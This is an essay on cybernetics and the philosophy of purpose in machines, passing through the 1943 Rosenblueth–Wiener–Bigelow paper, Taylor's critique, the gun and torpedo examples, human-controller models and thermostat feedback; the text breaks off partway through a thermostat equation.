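# Identifying purpose in machines: behaviour, internal organisation, and the examples of the gun and the thermostat

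## Two ways of studying a machine: by its behaviour and by its organisation

A gun hits what its user points it at, whereas a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism corrects its own course until it hits its target. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, used this contrast to argue that some machines have purposes of their own, while others only serve the purposes of people. They proposed to identify purposeful machines by their outward behaviour, leaving aside how they work inside. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, calls the essay central to the foundation of cybernetics, the study of control and complex systems that flourished from the late 1940s into the 1960s.

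Arturo Rosenblueth was a Mexican physiologist at Harvard Medical School, Norbert Wiener a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Julian Bigelow an engineer. During the Second World War, Wiener and Bigelow worked on a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. They came to think that feedback, the continual correction of a movement according to its error, plays a large part in voluntary human action. They asked Rosenblueth a question about this, and Wiener recalled in *Cybernetics*, five years after the essay, that the answer persuaded the three of them that the idea deserved a paper.

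### The two methods

The essay starts from any object that an observer can mark off from its surroundings. The object's output is any change it produces in those surroundings, and its input is any outside event that modifies it in any manner. Behaviouristic study examines the output and its relations to the input, and leaves out the object's structure and internal organisation. What the essay calls functional study makes that organisation its main subject and treats the object's relations with its surroundings as "relatively incidental". Someone studying the torpedo behaviouristically would plot the tracks of the ship and the torpedo and look for a turn in one that follows a turn in the other, while someone studying it functionally would open the casing and trace the connections from the sensor to the rudder.

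Wiener's wartime work had left him little choice about method. In *The Ontology of the Enemy* (Najafi and Galison, 2003), an interview by Sina Najafi, the historian of science Peter Galison explains that nobody on the ground could see or question an enemy pilot. Wiener therefore treated pilot and plane together as a black box, a unit whose performance one can describe without knowing its inner layout. Suppose the plane rocked from side to side every two seconds. A design fault, a clumsy pilot or periodic gusts of wind could each cause the rocking, and it made no difference to Wiener's predictions which one did.

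The behaviouristic method appeals to Rosenblueth and colleagues largely because it applies in the same way to machines and living things. Functional study reveals deep differences between them. Organisms consist mainly of colloids, including many large protein molecules, and machines mainly of metal. The fastest nerve fibres carry about a thousand impulses per second, while electrical machines reach a million or more. A television receiver builds its picture by scanning, at about 20 million detections per second, and so works like a retina with a single cone; a human eye has about 6.5 million cones and 115 million rods working simultaneously. A description confined to inputs and outputs leaves out all these differences. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, a doctoral thesis on purpose in living beings, quotes a remark that Rosenblueth and Wiener made two years later, that one can obtain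 "the same output for the same input with different physical structures". If so, similar behaviour is weak evidence of similar construction. It also means that a behavioural study can correctly find a cat and a torpedo alike while a functional study correctly finds them quite different.

### The classification, step by step

The essay defines behaviour as any change of an entity with respect to its surroundings. It acknowledges that this covers nearly everything, so it narrows the definition by a series of divisions.

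"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" first classifies behaviour by the source of its energy. Behaviour is active when the object itself supplies the energy in its output, even if it stored that energy from an earlier input. A torpedo running on its own motor would be active. Behaviour is passive when all the energy comes from the immediate input, as with a thrown object. A soaring bird's flight also counts as passive, because the bird controls energy that stays outside it, in the air.

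Active behaviour then divides into purposeful and purposeless, or random, behaviour. Purposeful behaviour is behaviour that "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", and the authors explain a goal as a "final condition": the object has come into "a definite correlation in time or in space" with something else, whether a thing or an event. For the torpedo, the final condition is to be where the ship is, at the moment when the ship is there. Purposeless behaviour is whatever an observer does not interpret in this way, and the roulette wheel is their example. (On this scheme nothing passive can be purposeful. Rosenblueth and Wiener gave that up in 1950, as Nahas notes, to make room for cases such as a compass needle.)

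Rosenblueth and colleagues grant that a critic might find the words "may be interpreted" in their definition of purpose too vague to support any distinction. They reply that people acting voluntarily select a purpose, not a movement. When someone decides to drink from a glass of water, the movement follows without her commanding certain muscles to contract by certain amounts in a certain order. They call this selection of a purpose "a physiological fact", as opposed to a matter of arbitrary interpretation. In their view, physiologists had so far failed to explain voluntary movement because stimulating the motor regions of the brain activates the pathways that lead out to the muscles but does not set off a purpose. They conclude that the concept of purpose is worth keeping, although they describe their definition as "relatively vague, and hence operationally largely meaningless".

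This is a decent argument that purposes exist, but it does not answer the critic, who wanted to know when an observer is right to interpret a machine's movements as directed to a goal. The next division, between purposeful behaviour with and without feedback, offers the only help on that point, and it is limited.

Engineers used "feedback" in two ways. In an amplifier with positive feedback, part of the output returns as input with the same sign and adds to the signal. With negative feedback, an object's distance from its goal controls what it does next, and signals from the goal restrain movements that would otherwise overshoot. Rosenblueth and colleagues mean negative feedback. Their example is a machine that chases a moving light, steering by the direction and intensity of the light that reaches it. Behaviour without feedback is more like a snake's strike at a frog, which is probably over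 before a nerve impulse could travel from the eye to the brain and on to the muscles.

The essay's best evidence comes from feedback that goes wrong. If the light-chasing machine overshoots when the light moves, it receives a stronger signal to turn back, overshoots further on the other side, and swings more and more widely until it misses the light altogether. Bigelow and Wiener had asked Rosenblueth whether any patients behave like this. He immediately thought of purpose tremor, which often accompanies injury to the cerebellum, a part of the brain at the back of the skull. The patient seems well at rest, but when he lifts a glass of water, his hand swings more and more widely as the glass nears his mouth, and the water spills. Wiener described healthy movement with the example of picking up a pencil. At each stage, a person reduces the amount by which the pencil is "not yet picked up",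 which requires the nervous system to receive continual reports of how much remains. The tremor is what one would expect if voluntary movement relies on such reports and something has upset the response to them. This is a single analogy, though a striking one, and Wiener claimed only that it confirmed a view about "at least some voluntary activity".

Rosenblueth and colleagues are not quite consistent about feedback. They write that all purposeful behaviour "may be considered to require negative feed-back", because some signal from the goal must direct the behaviour at some time, yet they also recognise purposeful behaviour without feedback. Nahas suggests that the word has two senses: a signal from the goal starts every purposeful act, but only in some acts do further signals keep correcting the course. This explains the case of the snake, which sees the frog before it strikes. It works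 less well for a machine that Rosenblueth and colleagues mention alongside the snake. Someone has set this machine to hit a luminous object, but it is insensitive to light, so no light signal from the target ever affects it. Whoever set it knew where the target was, and it is hard to see how the machine then differs from a gun that someone has aimed.

The last division is between predictive and non-predictive feedback behaviour. An amoeba only follows the source it reacts to, whereas a cat chasing a mouse runs toward where the mouse is going to be. The cat's prediction is first-order because it has to foresee only the mouse's path. Throwing a stone at a moving target is second-order prediction, since the thrower must also foresee the stone's path, and shooting with a sling or a bow and arrow requires prediction of a still higher order. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* suggests that part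 of the gap between human beings and other mammals may possibly lie in how many orders of prediction their nervous systems allow. The paper offers no tests of this idea, but it expresses the hope that the scale will lead to a series of increasingly complex tests for the behaviour of organisms.

Rosenblueth and colleagues made no great claim for their scheme as a whole. They say that each division picks out one feature that someone finds interesting and leaves "an amorphous remainder", and that one could just as well sort behaviour by whether the output is proportional to the input. They chose these divisions partly to make the word "teleology" usable again. It is the old name for explanation by ends or purposes, and scientists had come to distrust it because it seemed to require a cause that comes after its effect, as if the cat's future meeting with the mouse caused the chase. Rosenblueth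 and colleagues reserve "teleological" for purposeful behaviour under negative feedback. The light-chasing machine turns because of the light reaching it now, so no future event has to cause its movement, and a fully deterministic machine can be teleological in their sense.

### Where the definitions go beyond input and output

Nahas reads the classification as purely behaviouristic, with no appeal to what is inside the object. This seems right about how the classification was intended, but its actual definitions and examples draw on more than behaviour.

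An observer cannot always tell from a machine's input and output whether it is "active", meaning that it draws on its own store of energy. For example, two sealed boxes might each have a rod on one side and a lever on the other. In one, a push on the rod moves the lever through a linkage. In the other, the push releases a spring wound earlier, and the spring moves the lever. If the lever's movement is no stronger than the push, the two boxes have the same input and output for any single push, but the box with the linkage is passive and the box with the spring is active. Outside measurements will settle some cases, because an object that gives out more energy than it has just received must be drawing on a store. If the output energy is no greater than the input, an observer needs to know the box's history or look inside.

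The essay also mentions the makers of machines. It describes the clock as "designed, it is true, with a purpose", although it says the clock's movement is not purposeful, and it introduces its light-chasing machine as one that somebody designed to hit a moving light. These remarks may only be background. The clock fails the essay's test because of its performance, since its hands move toward no particular final condition. Still, a reader who already knows what a machine is for will easily see a goal in its movements, and an observer using only the behaviouristic method has to do without that knowledge.

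The basis that Rosenblueth and colleagues give for the concept of purpose, "the awareness of 'voluntary activity'", is harder to reconcile with studying behaviour alone. Awareness is not an output. People know about their own voluntary acts from the inside, and the supporting point about the motor regions of the brain concerns nerve pathways, which belong to functional study. A reasonable defence is that where a concept comes from need not settle how to apply it. People first learn what heat is by touching things and later measure it with thermometers, and they might likewise learn what purpose is from their own case and then use feedback as its outward sign. But the thermometer was accepted because it agreed with touch over a wide range of cases. For purpose, the essay has the glass of water and the tremor, which are both human cases. It extends the concept to the torpedo because the torpedo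 behaves similarly and because no qualitative difference between organisms and machines had appeared "so far".

A further difficulty is whether an observer can detect feedback itself from outside, which the thermostat brings out better than the torpedo does.

### "Functional", "function" and "functionalism"

Later writers on this subject use the word "functional" in senses that have little to do with its meaning in the 1943 essay, and one of these senses is nearly the opposite of that meaning.

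Functional study, as defined above, is the study of internal organisation, whereas functionalism is a position in the philosophy of mind about causal roles. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004), it is the doctrine that a mental state is the kind of state it is because of the part it plays in its system, whatever its internal constitution. In a deliberately simple version, pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to produce the belief that something is wrong with the body, the desire to be rid of the state, and wincing or moaning. Neurons can fill that role in humans, and silicon might fill it in something else.

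Functionalists care little about materials, and in this respect their approach resembles behaviouristic study rather than functional study. But they do care about inner states and how those states connect. A man may believe that it is going to rain and still leave his umbrella at home because he enjoys singing in the rain. What he does depends on what else he believes and wants, so no list of inputs and outputs for the belief alone will capture it. Philosophers fully developed functionalism only in the last third of the twentieth century, so it is not part of the original argument.

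"Function" also has an everyday sense, in which a thing's function is what it is for. The function of a heart, for example, is to pump blood. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2008) distinguishes this from functionalism, because saying that mental states have functions is a much weaker claim than saying that they consist entirely in having those functions. It compares the functionalist's claim to saying that anything that traps or kills mice counts as a mousetrap. A mousetrap can illustrate all of this vocabulary. Taking one apart to see how the latch holds the spring is functional study. A functionalist would define a mousetrap as anything that catches mice, whatever it is made of. In the everyday sense, a trap that has rusted solid still has the function of catching mice, even though it no longer works.

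"Function" and related words are used inconsistently, both in the essay and in discussions of it. Rosenblueth and colleagues propose that the "main function" of the cerebellum is to control feedback in purposeful movement, which is function in the everyday sense. Nahas reports that the historian Roberto Cordeschi gives the name "machine functionalism" to the thesis that different structures can produce the same behaviour, although this thesis is what lets behaviouristic study proceed independently of functional study. The essay's closing lines are harder to interpret. They distinguish teleology from causality by saying that causality implies a "functional relationship", while teleology is concerned with behaviour. Nahas tentatively takes this to mean that causes belong to functional study and purposes to behaviouristic study, so that the old worry about future causes confuses two points of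 view. That reading would make sense of an obscure passage. But one of Rosenblueth's colleagues was a mathematician, and "functional relationship" may mean only that one quantity depends on another, in which case the passage gives Nahas's reading much less support.

### Intentionality, and two examples from elsewhere

Discussions of whether a machine can have a purpose soon involve the concept of intentionality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* defines it as the capacity of a mind or mental state to be about, or to represent, things, properties or states of affairs. Intending to do something is one example, but beliefs, hopes and fears are also about things. Franz Brentano, who brought the idea into modern philosophy in 1874, held that all mental states have intentionality and that nothing else does. He also pointed out that a mental state can be about something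 that does not exist. For example, a person can admire Sherlock Holmes even though he does not exist, whereas Cleopatra can kiss Caesar only if both of them exist.

The 1943 essay does not use the word "intentionality". It defines a goal as a correlation between the behaving object and some other object or event. At first sight this is more like a kiss, which requires two existing things, than like admiration, which can be directed at something that doesn't exist. In Najafi and Galison, Galison describes Wiener as coming to suspect that self-correction is all there is to intentionality, but he seems to mean intending, as when a pilot intends to turn left. A reader can accept the essay's account of purpose without deciding whether self-correction also gives a machine states that are about something.

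The 1943 essay mentions neither the thermostat nor the heat-seeking missile, two machines that now dominate the debate. According to Nahas, the philosopher Ralph Barton Perry and the psychologist Clark Hull compared purposive behaviour in organisms with machines like the thermostat. In 1948 Wiener used the household thermostat as an example of a feedback chain with no human being in it. The example has since become associated with the earlier essay, and Nahas lists thermostats beside torpedoes when he summarises its classification. The closest thing in the essay to a heat-seeking missile is an imaginary machine that chases a light. The missile comes up sixty years later in Najafi and Galison, when Najafi asks whether a "heat-guided missile" would have intentionality and Galison replies with the objections that the philosopher Richard Taylor raised in 1950.

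## The gun: whether the purpose lies in the machine or in its user

Rosenblueth and colleagues argued that a person can have a purpose for a machine without the machine's own performance having one. They used the gun to rebut the common view that all machines are purposeful, a natural view because people seldom build a machine without a reason. The makers of a roulette wheel have a use for it, but that use depends on the wheel favouring no number, so they take trouble to make its behaviour purposeless. The gun illustrates the same point with a user's purpose instead of a maker's.

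### The argument from random firing

The essay gives the gun a single sentence, and a reader has to supply some of the steps. In full, the argument seems to be this:

1. A person can use a gun for a definite purpose, such as hitting a target.
2. A person can also fire the same gun at random, with no target.
3. The gun works equally well either way. The powder burns, the bullet leaves the barrel, and the mechanism does nothing different.
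4. If reaching a goal belonged to the gun's own performance, the gun could not work properly without pursuing that goal.
5. Therefore "the attainment of a goal is not intrinsic to the performance of the gun".

The essay contains the first two steps and the conclusion. The third and fourth are needed to get from one to the other.

A gun's behaviour is active under the essay's classification, because the cartridge holds the energy that drives the bullet and the pull on the trigger only releases it. The gun must therefore fail to count as purposeful because its behaviour is not directed toward a goal.

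Nahas explains that philosophers have long contrasted intrinsic purpose, which a living thing has through its own activity, with extrinsic purpose, which a knife gets from its maker or user. He thinks the 1943 essay uses "intrinsic" very differently. Rosenblueth and colleagues apply the word to a machine's performance, and they seem to mean only that an observer can find the goal in what the machine does. A torpedo could be intrinsically purposeful in their sense even though a navy built it and chose its targets.

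Even with this modest meaning, the argument appears to prove too much. A crew can launch a target-seeking torpedo into an empty sea, by mistake or as a test, and it will run properly until its fuel runs out without reaching anything. If random firing shows that a gun has no purpose of its own, such a launch should show the same about the torpedo. Replying that the torpedo is still looking for a ship assumes that it has a purpose, which is the point in dispute. The argument would also count against people. A person can wave an arm at random, but nobody concludes from this that she has no purpose when she reaches for a glass.

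The best repair is to ask what each machine would do if its target moved. If a ship comes within range of the torpedo and turns, the torpedo turns too, whatever the torpedo's crew intended. If a target steps aside after someone has fired a gun, the bullet still goes to where the target was. Nahas describes a similar contrast that the psychologist Edwin Holt drew in 1915. Holt imagined a creature with one light-sensitive spot that works a fin on the opposite side of its body. He compared this single reflex to a lit rocket, which flies wherever it is pointing. With a second spot and fin, the creature can swim toward a light, and Holt thought that only then does its behaviour refer to something outside it.

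This repair saves the contrast between the gun and the torpedo, but it changes the argument. It no longer matters that people can fire guns at random, because a gun fired only at targets would also fail the test. A single track may not be enough for an observer to apply the test. A torpedo running straight into an anchored ship looks the same with or without a target-seeking mechanism, and the observer would need a moving ship or several launches to tell the difference. The machine that someone sets to hit a luminous object, although it cannot sense light, now fails the test too, so it no longer counts as purposeful.

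The repaired test also explains why one might say that the torpedo has a goal of its own. If it circles round and heads for the ship that launched it, it keeps correcting its course to hit the ship, even though the crew want it to miss. What the crew want then conflicts with what the machine's movements tend toward. A gun can injure its owner, but it never corrects its aim against the owner's wishes.

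### The stopped clock and the weighted roulette wheel

The philosopher Richard Taylor attacked the definition of purpose by looking for things that satisfy it but plainly have no purpose. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), he explained that the essay deserved examination because cybernetics had given it a significance that was not fully apparent when it came out. He thought its basic terms were too loose. He noted that the essay defines behaviour so broadly that a perfectly still object "behaves" whenever other things move around it. A gun lying on a table would be behaving while somebody walked past.

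Taylor had a similar complaint about "correlation". The essay's definition of a goal depends on this word, yet Rosenblueth and colleagues use it only once and do not define it. Taylor took it in its ordinary sense, in which two things are correlated if they have some mutual relationship. He also considered a stricter sense, in which the relationship is constant, as it is between the two hands of a clock, but thought this would not alter their argument.

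Nahas reports the two counterexamples that follow from this. The essay had denied that a clock has a purpose because it has no final condition. But if a clock happens to break down at midnight on 1 January, its hands reach a final position that is correlated in time with an event, the start of the year. Similarly, if someone adds a weight to a roulette wheel, it no longer stops at random. On the 1943 definition, both the broken clock and the weighted wheel would have acquired an intrinsic purpose.

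Rosenblueth and colleagues could point to the words "may be interpreted" in their definition and reply that nobody would interpret a breakdown as directed to a goal. This is true, but it is hard to explain why without going beyond behaviour. Suppose the host of a New Year party has rigged a second clock to stop at midnight. The two clocks move in the same way until midnight and stop in the same position. An observer who says that only one of them stopped for a purpose must be relying on knowledge of the host.

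Taylor concluded that one cannot pick out the goal of an inanimate process without tacitly bringing in human purposes. For example, a bullet fired from a gun passes through a paper target and stops in the bank of earth behind it. Taken literally, the final condition is that the bullet is in the earth, but people say that the goal was the paper because they know what the shooter cared about. One could say the same of the torpedo, whose wreckage ends on the seabed although people take the ship to be its goal.

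However, an observer has a reason to treat the ship as the torpedo's goal, regardless of the navy's wishes. The torpedo changes course if the ship moves, but its course would be the same if the seabed were a hundred metres deeper. Feedback therefore allows an observer to choose between the many conditions a machine ends up in by finding the one whose changes the machine follows.

Whether this fully answers Taylor depends on how one defines feedback. The essay's definition mentions a goal, so an observer would have to know the goal before identifying the feedback. Taylor avoided this circularity by saying that an object is controlled by negative feedback when the effects of its behaviour act back on it, indirectly, to oppose whatever it is doing. This definition may include too much. As a parachutist falls faster, air resistance increases and slows her, until she falls at a steady speed. Unless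 "indirectly" excludes this case, she is under feedback control, with that speed as her goal. Taylor's charge seems to me too strong for the torpedo, though it shows that the definition of purpose needs a better account of feedback.

### The reply and the chasing car

The October 1950 issue of Philosophy of Science contained Taylor's paper, a reply by Rosenblueth and Wiener, and a rejoinder in which Taylor explained purpose by belief and desire. Rosenblueth and Wiener now accepted some passive behaviour as purposeful, including, according to Nahas, that of the weighted roulette wheel and the compass needle. But they still insisted that purpose must "be recognizable from the nature of the act", not from study of the acting object's structure or speculation about it.

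When Rosenblueth and Wiener accepted the roulette wheel as purposeful, they removed the contradiction that Taylor had found, but they also made purpose very common. If a weighted wheel has a purpose because it settles with its heavy side down, then a marble that rolls to the bottom of a bowl seems to have one too. They could accept this because they still had the narrower class of behaviour under negative feedback, but an observer then learns little about a machine by calling it "purposeful".

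They had a good answer to the stopped clock. A compass needle swings back to north when pushed aside, and the weighted wheel comes to rest in the same place when spun again. If someone moves the stopped clock's hands to three o'clock, however, they stay there. Even without looking inside the clock, an observer who can repeat the act therefore has grounds for treating it differently from the needle and the wheel. The rigged clock at the party fails in the same way. A consistent behaviourist should say that the host has a purpose and neither clock does, just as the shooter has a purpose and the gun does not.

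Rosenblueth and Wiener also offered an example of their own, which opens *The Engineering of Purpose*, a chapter on the history of feedback control. A car follows a man along a road "with the clear purpose of running him down". They ask what important difference it makes to an analysis of the car's behaviour whether a human being or a set of mechanical sense organs and controls is driving it.

It makes very little difference to the man on the road. He needs to know that the car will turn when he turns, and this is true in both cases. Wiener later made the comparison more exact in the second edition of *Cybernetics*, where he contrasts the black box with a "white box", which engineers have built to a known plan. An engineer feeds the same random signal into a black box and a set of white boxes, compares their outputs, and adjusts how much each white box contributes. The combination can come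 to behave as the black box does, even though its internal structure is "vastly different". Wiener was writing about electrical apparatus, but one can imagine building a substitute for the driver in a similar way.

The example has two weaknesses as an answer to Taylor. First, it starts by describing the car as having a clear purpose, whereas Taylor wanted to know how an observer could establish that purpose. A driver who only wants to frighten the man may steer exactly like one who wants to kill him, until the last second. Second, the two cars behave alike only in a limited range of circumstances. If the man shouted that he was not the person the driver was looking for, a human driver might stop, but a mechanism that steers by the man's position would not. This is still a difference in behaviour, so it does not refute the behaviouristic method, but it shows how much an observer would have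 to test before calling the two the same. *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior* (1951), a comment with the same title as the reply, suggested that the whole exchange had overlooked the psychological side of the problem.

The example also compares complete systems, since by "the car" Rosenblueth and Wiener mean the car together with whatever steers it. A car with no driver and no mechanism to steer it has no more purpose than a gun, because anyone can drive it anywhere. If Rosenblueth and Wiener had treated the gun in the same way, they would have included the gunner.

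### Four ways to draw the boundary

The 1943 essay allows this because it gives no rule for where the object under study ends. An anti-aircraft gun shows how much depends on where that boundary is drawn.

The gun alone consists of the barrel, the firing mechanism and the shells. Its inputs are the direction in which someone has turned the barrel and the pull on the trigger, and its output is a shell. The gun does nothing when the aircraft turns, so although it is active, it has no goal on the repaired test.

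If the gunner is counted as part of the object, the inputs also include light from the aircraft and from the shells. When he sees his shells pass behind the aircraft, he swings the barrel further ahead, so the output depends on the distance between the shells and the aircraft. This is purposeful behaviour under feedback, and it involves second-order prediction, like throwing a stone at a moving target. The gunner could still decide to fire at random, but this would only show that the system sometimes has no target.

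The period the observer chooses also matters here. No signal from the aircraft affects an ordinary shell once it has left the barrel, so a single shot resembles the snake's strike at the frog. Feedback appears only over a series of shots, when the gunner uses one miss to correct the next shot, so an observer who studied each shot separately would find none.

Engineers can replace the gunner with automatic tracking. Instruments measure where the aircraft is, a predictor calculates where it will be when the shell arrives, and motors turn the barrel. The gun itself is unchanged, but it is now part of a machine that follows aircraft on its own. By the standard that Rosenblueth and colleagues apply to the torpedo, this machine has a purpose.

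Even so, the predictor may still depend on the people who prepared it. Wiener explains that its settings depend on long acquaintance with the statistics of the kind of path it has to predict. Mathematicians could work these out beforehand, or a computer could derive them from paths the machine had observed. People supply part of what makes the prediction good in the first case, while the machine acquires it in the second. Both kinds of predictor might track a given aircraft equally well, so someone who observed only that engagement could not tell which kind was in use.

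Finally, we can draw the boundary to include the officer who switches the system on and decides which aircraft to fire at and when to stop. If a friendly aircraft flies over, the tracking machine follows it just as it would follow an enemy, and the officer switches the machine off. This larger system has a different goal, something like keeping enemy aircraft away from a city. Shooting down the friendly aircraft would be a success for the tracking machine but a failure for the larger system. An observer could detect this difference by sending over aircraft of both kinds.

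Whether the purpose of this gun lies in the machine or in its user depends on which object is being described. The barrel has no goal, the tracking machine has the goal of hitting whatever it is following, and the system that includes the officer has the goal of hitting only some aircraft.

An observer can create or remove purpose by redrawing the boundary of the system, but this is a weaker reason to call purpose arbitrary than it seems. Whether money was gained in a month also depends on whether one counts a single bank account or the whole household's, since a transfer between spouses changes each account's balance but not the household total. Nobody infers that gains are imaginary. Once the observer has fixed the boundary, whether the object inside it corrects its errors is a matter of fact.

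The contrast between the gun and the torpedo is weaker, however, because Rosenblueth and colleagues counted the steering mechanism as part of the torpedo but did not count the gunner as part of the gun. A torpedo without its target-seeking mechanism is much like a gun, and a gun with its gunner is much like a target-seeking torpedo. The remaining difference is that machinery steers the torpedo, so it keeps correcting its course after launch even if everyone walks away, while an ordinary gun left unattended does nothing further. This matters a great deal to a weapon's designer and to the people it is aimed at, but it is a difference in where the correction takes place, and it does not show that machines and people have different kinds of purpose.

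A toilet tank shows how a person and a machine can exchange roles. *The Engineering of Purpose* describes how a float in the tank opens a valve when the water is low and closes it when the water reaches the desired level. If the valve fails to open, the user has to refill the tank by hand after each flush, taking care to stop at the right level. The person now does the float's job, and the tank fills to about the same level as before.

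### The person as a component

Wartime engineers had practical reasons to treat people in this way. Wiener had done so with the enemy pilot, and *The Engineering of Purpose* adds the operator on the ground. In its account, Wiener and Bigelow realised that a machine had to be goal-directed to behave like a human operator, and that this required negative feedback. Nahas links this history to the essay's outlook through Galison, who called cybernetics, game theory and operations research "Manichean sciences", after the struggle against an enemy intelligence. In these sciences, successful prediction and control mattered more than questions about what purpose really is.

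Later engineers measured how far the comparison holds. Gaines (1969), in *Linear and Nonlinear Models of the Human Controller*, reviewed experiments in which a person uses a stick to keep an error on a display small. The error is e = r − c, where r is the signal to follow and c is the controlled machine's output. The person responds with a stick movement, m. The engineers divide m into a part correlated with the error and a "remnant", n, that is independent of it. The stick movement drives the machine, which changes c and therefore the displayed error, so the person is part of a feedback loop.

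In the earliest of these studies that Gaines reports, from 1947, Tustin proposed that an "appropriate linear law" might describe the main part of an operator's behaviour, despite its irregularities. Under a linear law, the response to two signals together is the sum of the responses to each. In 1963, Hall tested highly skilled pilots on simulated controls with the dynamics of an aircraft. He counted a pilot as acting linearly if the remnant, the part of the output that the linear law leaves out, had an average size less than 5 per cent of that of the whole output. The pilots met this standard for aircraft with a fairly quick and well-damped response.

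For one group of such aircraft, Hall's equation for the pilot was

K(s) = 0.16 (1 + 0.67s) e^(−0.2s) / (1 + 0.2s),

where K is inches of stick movement per degree of error and multiplying by s stands for taking a rate of change. The exponential term is a delay of 0.2 seconds, about the length of a simple reaction time, and the denominator smooths the response. Leaving the delay and smoothing aside, the pilot moves the stick by 0.16 times the sum of the error and 0.67 times the rate at which the error is growing. A steady error of 5 degrees produces a movement of 0.8 inches. If the error is 5 degrees and growing by 3 degrees per second, the movement is about 1.1 inches, because the pilot is responding to roughly where the error will be two-thirds of a second later. The 1943 essay called this kind of behaviour predictive, and here it appears as a single number in an equation.

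These results support Rosenblueth and Wiener's point about the car, at least for tasks of this kind. An engineer could replace the pilot with a circuit that follows the same equation, and the aircraft would respond in nearly the same way. Hall also found that pilots acted linearly when they rated an aircraft's handling as good, so the equation is most accurate for the aircraft that manufacturers would want to build.

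The same experiments also give reasons for caution. When the simulated aircraft was slow and poorly damped, Hall's pilots added what he called a "rather frantic switching" of the stick between its two extremes, sometimes at moments unrelated to the error's passing through zero. Diamantides had reported something similar in 1958. He thought that the pilots were deliberately disturbing the aircraft to learn how it would respond. If he was right, some of what the equation leaves over as remnant was also purposeful, though its purpose was to learn about the aircraft rather than to reduce the error. An observer who knew only the equation would have discarded the evidence of that purpose.

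Gaines explains why the equation tends to work best when the person is doing well. Any remnant that reaches the controlled machine increases the error on average, so a person can keep the error small only if little of the remnant gets through. The model also leaves out whatever the person does that has little effect on the machine. The equation therefore fits a successful pilot closely partly because the task leaves the pilot little opportunity to do anything else that would noticeably affect the machine.

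Gaines also warns that a machine can seem to adapt when it has not. Suppose a switch outputs +1 when its input is positive and −1 when it is negative. An engineer who fits a linear model to this switch will measure its "gain", the size of the output relative to the input. If the inputs become ten times as large, the output stays the same size and the measured gain falls to a tenth. The switch then seems to have adapted to larger errors by responding more gently, though it works exactly as before. Gaines calls such adaptation an artefact of the modelling, unrelated to any effort to improve performance. An observer who sees only inputs and outputs could make this mistake about a machine and attribute to it an aim that it does not have.

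### The person and the gun as one agent

The engineers included the person in the system because this helped them predict what the system would do. In *On Technical Mediation*, the sociologist Bruno Latour (1994) included the gun to explain who or what acts. He began with the American dispute between the slogan that guns kill people and the gun lobby's reply that people do. Latour argues that both sides are wrong to attribute the action to the gun or the person alone. In his view, when someone picks up a gun, the two form a third agent, which may have a goal the person did not have before. Someone who meant only to injure may, with a gun in hand, come to want to kill.

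Latour claims that combining a person with a gun can change the goal. This goes further than the example of the anti-aircraft gun, where gun and gunner together had a goal that the gun lacked but the gunner already had. As a claim about people, it is plausible, since what someone can easily do often affects what he decides to do. It is less clear that the change requires a third agent made up of the person and the gun. One could say that the gun gave the person a new option and he changed his mind. The gun would then be one cause of the new purpose, as an insult might be, but the purpose would still belong to the person.

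Martin Peterson and Andreas Spahn defended a similar position in *Can Technological Artefacts Be Moral Agents?* (2011), a response to the philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek's proposal that moral agency is distributed over people and artefacts. They argued that artefacts such as bridges, word processors and bombs can never be moral agents or parts of them, and that artefacts are neutral tools with at most instrumental value.

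Peterson and Spahn's conclusion is about moral agency, and it does little to challenge the 1943 account of purpose. An engineer can treat the gun and gunner as one feedback loop to predict where the shells will go, and a court can still hold only the gunner responsible. The difference between purpose and responsibility is clearer with automatic tracking. Once the officer has switched the machine on, it makes all the corrections, and the officer may not know which way the barrel is pointing. Rosenblueth and colleagues would call the machine purposeful, but Peterson and Spahn would still consider it a tool, so responsibility would have to lie with the officer or someone else who built or used it.

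## The thermostat: what correlations between input and output can show

An observer can see feedback in a torpedo's track, because the torpedo turns when its target ship turns. Feedback in a thermostat is harder to see because, when the thermostat works well, the temperature it responds to hardly changes, so an observer who compares its input with its output may find almost no correlation between them.

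### How a thermostat works

A simple household thermostat contains a strip of two metals that expand by different amounts as they warm. As the room warms, the strip bends until, at a certain temperature, it opens a switch and turns the furnace off. When the room cools, the strip straightens and closes the switch, turning the furnace on again. Turning the dial changes the switching temperature, called the set point. Dubberly Design Office's *Systems Theory in Design* (2020), a set of teaching slides, traces the same loop in an air conditioner. Cooling lowers the temperature until it reaches the set point and turns the cooling off. The temperature then rises until it turns the cooling on again.

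Psychologists and philosophers took an interest in self-regulating machines well before cybernetics. Ralph Barton Perry, who compared purposive behaviour with the thermostat, and the psychologist Howard Warren were both writing about purpose by 1917. Nahas counts them among the "purposive behaviorists", who agreed that psychology should study behaviour rather than introspection but thought it could still use the concept of purpose. Wiener knew Perry at Harvard and later corresponded with him from Cambridge, but Nahas calls the evidence that this group influenced cybernetics limited and circumstantial.

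The thermostat does not fit the 1943 definition of a goal as a "final condition" well. A torpedo's chase ends when it reaches the ship, but a thermostat turns the furnace on and off all winter, so the reasoning that ruled out the clock seems to count against the thermostat too. The definition also requires a correlation with some other object or event, and it is unclear what that object or event would be, since a set point is only a position on a dial.

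It helps to define a goal instead as the state to which a system returns after a disturbance. This tendency to return distinguished the compass needle from the stopped clock. Nahas quotes the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch, who wrote of servomechanisms in 1950 that "the state toward which they return the system is the goal". Rosenblueth had good reason to think of goals this way too, because he had worked for more than a decade with Walter Cannon, the physiologist known for his research on homeostasis, the body's maintenance of steady internal conditions. The thermostat meets this definition, provided an observer can tell that the room returned to its temperature because of the thermostat.

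### Why a good thermostat hides its own input

The difficulty is easiest to see with a heater that varies its output smoothly instead of switching on and off. Let T be the temperature of the room and r the set point. Let d be the temperature the room would have with no heating, which depends on the weather, and h the number of degrees that the heater adds. The heater adds K degrees for every degree by which the room falls short of the set point:

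h = K(r − T)

T = h + d

Putting the first equation into the second gives T = K(r − T) + d. Collecting the terms in T gives T(1 + K) = Kr + d, and therefore

T = (Kr + d) / (1 + K).

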